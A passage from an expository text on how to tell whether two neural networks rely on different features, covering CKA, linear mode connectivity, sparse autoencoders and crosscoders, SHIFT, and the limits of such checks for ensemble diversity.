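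where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two networks arrange the pictures in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

CKA measures what the networks encode, which can be very different from what they use. Suppose each network encodes two properties of a picture, and the properties are all independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1.

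| Network 1 stores | Network 2 stores | Network 1 uses | Network 2 uses | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal, ground | animal, ground | animal | ground | 1 |
| ground, 3 × brightness | ground, 3 × sharpness | ground | ground | 0.01 |

The two networks in the first row rely on different features but look identical under CKA. The two in the second row would make the same mistakes but look unrelated, because CKA mostly reflects large values that neither network's last layer uses.

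CKA also gives only one number for a whole dataset. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures differences for each picture. It finds the 50 ImageNet training pictures most similar to that picture according to each network, then counts how many the networks have in common. If one network places the beach cow among cows and another places it among camels, the overlap is small.

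They then trained a small predictor to estimate the overlap from one network's representation alone. Its predictions correlated with the true overlap at 0.71 to 0.75 for three large image models, and at 0.41 to 0.66 on nine other datasets. An operator could therefore guess, without running other models, which inputs they would encode differently. The predictions are less reliable for very unusual inputs, and the correlation fell to 0.39 with the heaviest noise.

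These differences are only weakly related to errors. Across the nine datasets, the rank correlation between representational disagreement and a classifier's loss averaged 0.18 for the measured values and 0.21 for the predicted ones. If every network places the beach cow among camels on sand, the overlap is high and the picture wrongly appears safe.

### A straight line between two networks

Two networks with the same architecture can also be compared through their weights. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the full lists of weights, and mix them in varying proportions:

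$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_1+t\,\theta_2$$

Each value of $t$ between 0 and 1 gives a new network. The two original networks are linearly connected if the loss stays low for every $t$, and separated by a barrier if it rises in between. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that networks separated by a barrier are mechanistically dissimilar.

The conjecture applies only when the two networks' hidden units are in matching order. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the order of a network's weights but not its answers. Averaging the weights of the original and the swapped copy would mix unrelated units and could create a barrier between two networks that compute exactly the same thing. Researchers therefore first reorder the units to match as well as possible. They may not find the best order, so a barrier is evidence, but not proof, that the networks rely on different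 features.

Lubana and colleagues showed that the conjecture holds for a small network with one hidden layer in a simplified setting, and tested it on larger networks with the box pictures. They found curved low-loss paths between networks trained with and without boxes, but no straight ones, even after reordering the neurons. A box-reliant network fine-tuned with a small learning rate stayed connected to the original and still relied on the box. After fine-tuning with a large learning rate, the network no longer relied on the box, and a loss barrier separated it from the original.

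They also used barriers to change what a network relies on, with a fine-tuning method that pushes the network across a barrier and makes its average internal response the same with and without boxes. In the earlier experiment, this raised accuracy with randomly placed boxes from 23.6% to 73.4%. When only the box indicated the class, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 8.8%, which is about chance.

Two networks can rely on different features even when there is no barrier between them. In the simple cow-and-camel classifier, the lead of "camel" was $w_a a+w_b b$, and the training loss depended only on $w_a+w_b$. This sum is 4 everywhere on the straight line from the animal model (4, 0) to the background model (0, 4), so the loss is constant along the line, although one model uses only the animal and the other only the background. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions and expect them mainly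 when the features are about equally complex.

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, examined whether connected networks also share errors. They trained copies of a network on different halves of CIFAR-10 and made ensembles from networks on the line between the copies' weights. In one such ResNet ensemble, two members gave the same wrong label to 19.7% of test pictures on average, compared with 10.5% for networks trained from different starting weights. The difference probably overstates the effect of connection, since mixtures of the same two networks necessarily resemble each other. The connected ensembles were also less accurate, so there were more errors to share.

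The loss along the line can mislead too. In one experiment, Hepburn and colleagues found no loss barrier on the test data, even though the accuracy of the mixed networks dropped by about 16 percentage points. The original networks had overfitted, so their test loss was already high enough to hide the drop.

### Matching and removing internal features

Sparse autoencoders come closer to listing the features that a network has. They rewrite a network's internal state $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

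$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is a direction, $f_i$ is how active it is, $b$ is a constant, and most of the $f_i$ are zero for any one input. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a direction and name it, for example "sand" or "horns". A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models, and each entry has one direction per model. If an entry's direction is long in one model and almost zero in the other, the entry belongs only to the first model.

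A standard crosscoder tends to find shared features, because a dictionary entry that helps describe both models reduces the training loss on both. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the dictionary for each model. They compared two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and found a Qwen feature linked to the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature linked to claims of American superiority. Strengthening each feature shifted the model's answers in the expected direction, so these features affect the output.

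In an artificial test with known features, the new version found more of the features exclusive to one model than the standard version did, but it usually also produced more false positives, some of which were shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because a safety audit should not miss anything unusual. For someone checking an ensemble, false positives are more dangerous than missed features, because they make the members look more different than they are.

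The names that people give to features can also mislead. In *DECODE* (2026), an expert examined one feature active on words such as "station" and "Stanford", and another active only on "state". Each description looked reasonable on its own, but comparing them showed that the features split words beginning with "sta" arbitrarily into "state" and the rest. Likewise, features from two members could have different names but each cover part of the same shortcut.

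To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers set the feature's activity to zero and see whether the output changes. Removing any feature may do some damage, so they compare the result with the effect of removing other features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports a test on a language model in which removing nine selected features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

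A model may rely on a feature even if removing that feature doesn't change its prediction. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an image classifier in which suppressing any one of eight selected features never changed the predicted class, apparently because the evidence was spread over many features. Similarly, a model that identifies animals by their background might have separate features for sand, dunes and a bare horizon. Removing "sand" would leave the other two, and the model would still classify a cow on a beach as a camel.

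Looking inside a network can also reveal shortcuts that nobody listed in advance. *Certified Circuits* (2026) isolates the part of an image network that recognises a given class, keeping only the units that are selected consistently when the example pictures vary. For digital watches, the discarded units responded mostly to things that appear alongside watches, such as hands and wrists. Without them, the isolated part was 34% smaller and its accuracy improved by 26%.

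### Classifiers that behave identically

The interpretability researcher Samuel Marks has posed the hardest version of this task as a research problem. Two classifiers give the same answer on every available input, but one uses the intended feature and the other uses a shortcut. The researcher must find out which is which. An example is telling the animal model from the background model when there are no photographs of cows on beaches. In an easier version, the researcher has inputs on which the classifiers differ, but no labels for them.

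Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, solved a simple case, though with one suspect classifier instead of a pair. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession agreed on every training example. The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Their method, SHIFT, has three main steps:

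1. Estimate how much each sparse feature contributes to the classifier's answers on the training data, and keep the most important ones. There were 67.
2. Look at text that activates each feature and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task. The team judged that 55 were not, many of them because they concerned gender.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero and, optionally, retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous data.

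They then tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% means no connection between the two.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
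| Trained with labels for all four groups | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on labels that SHIFT did not have. The same approach failed with individual neurons because the team could not tell what the neurons represented.

However, gender is an easy shortcut to recognise, because a feature that is active on "she" and "her" plainly has nothing to do with being a nurse. A feature for "true" would be much harder to separate from one for "what experts believe", since almost the same sentences would activate both. The team also interpreted the features using a large general collection of text, which presumably mentions some male nurses. The sparse features left 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's internal state unexplained, and another shortcut could remain there.

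*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) extended SHIFT to Gemma-2-2B, a model roughly 30 times as large, and replaced the human judge with a language model. Removing features again made a biased classifier more accurate. But this version used knowledge of the unwanted signal to choose the candidate features, and someone facing Marks's problem would not have that knowledge.

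### A shared feature outside the test

All of these tests have a common limit, which follows from a short argument:

1. Each test covers certain candidate features (edits, regions of a picture or dictionary entries) and a certain set of inputs.
2. Two models may share a feature that is not among the candidates, or that changes their answers only on inputs outside the set.
3. Such a feature need not affect the result of the test, so two models can pass and still fail together.

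Suppose one member computes its score for "camel" minus its score for "cow" as $3a+2c$, and another computes this difference as $3b+2c$. As before, $a$ is −1 for a cow and +1 for a camel, and $b$ is −1 for grass and +1 for sand. The new number $c$ represents the warmth of the light and is −1 in the training photographs of cows and +1 in those of camels.

| Photograph | First member's lead | Second member's lead |
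|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass, cool light | −5 (cow) | −5 (cow) |
| Animal changed to a camel | +1 (camel) | −5 (cow) |
| Ground changed to sand | −5 (cow) | +1 (camel) |
| Light changed to +1 | −1 (cow) | −1 (cow) |
| Cow on grass at sunset, light at +2 | +1 (camel) | +1 (camel) |

Changing the animal and the ground correctly shows that the members rely on different features. If the engineers also think to vary the light, but only within its usual range, no label changes. But at sunset, both members mistake an ordinary cow on grass for a camel.

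Better tools make the list of features longer but do not complete it. A sparse dictionary can include features that no engineer would have suggested, but it learns them from a particular set of inputs. More generally, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that several explanations often fit the same record of a network's computations. It recommends showing all the explanations that fit, so that researchers can see which further tests would narrow them down.

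A partial check can still rule out a specific common cause of error. Suppose an operator fears that both models rely on the ground in photographs, and replaces the ground in 300 randomly chosen ones. If one model's label never changes, the operator can be 95% confident that this edit would change that model's label on no more than about 1% of similar photographs. The ground is then unlikely to mislead both models on such photographs, whatever other features they share. A hospital can check in the same way for hospital tokens and chest drains, which are known shortcuts in X-rays.

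Another reply is that shared features matter to operators only because they lead to shared errors, which operators can sometimes count directly. Hepburn and colleagues also prefer to judge diversity by how often models make the same mistakes. Models that rely on different features can still fail together, since fog can hide both a cow and the ground beneath it. Suppose a hospital has 200 X-rays that its two-class model is known to have misread. A second model, which relies on different features, misreads 120 of them too, while a third, whose features are more similar to the first model's, misreads only 60. By disagreeing with the first model, the third would have exposed 140 of the errors and the second only 80.

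The hospital would also need X-rays that its model had read correctly, to see how many false alarms each checker raises. It needs labelled X-rays because models that share a shortcut can pass the label-free tests of independence described earlier. If all 200 failures came from the old scanner, the counts are weak evidence of how the checkers would perform on images from a new one. If engineers suspect that the new scanner will cause trouble, they can alter old X-rays to resemble its images and check whether both models' answers change.
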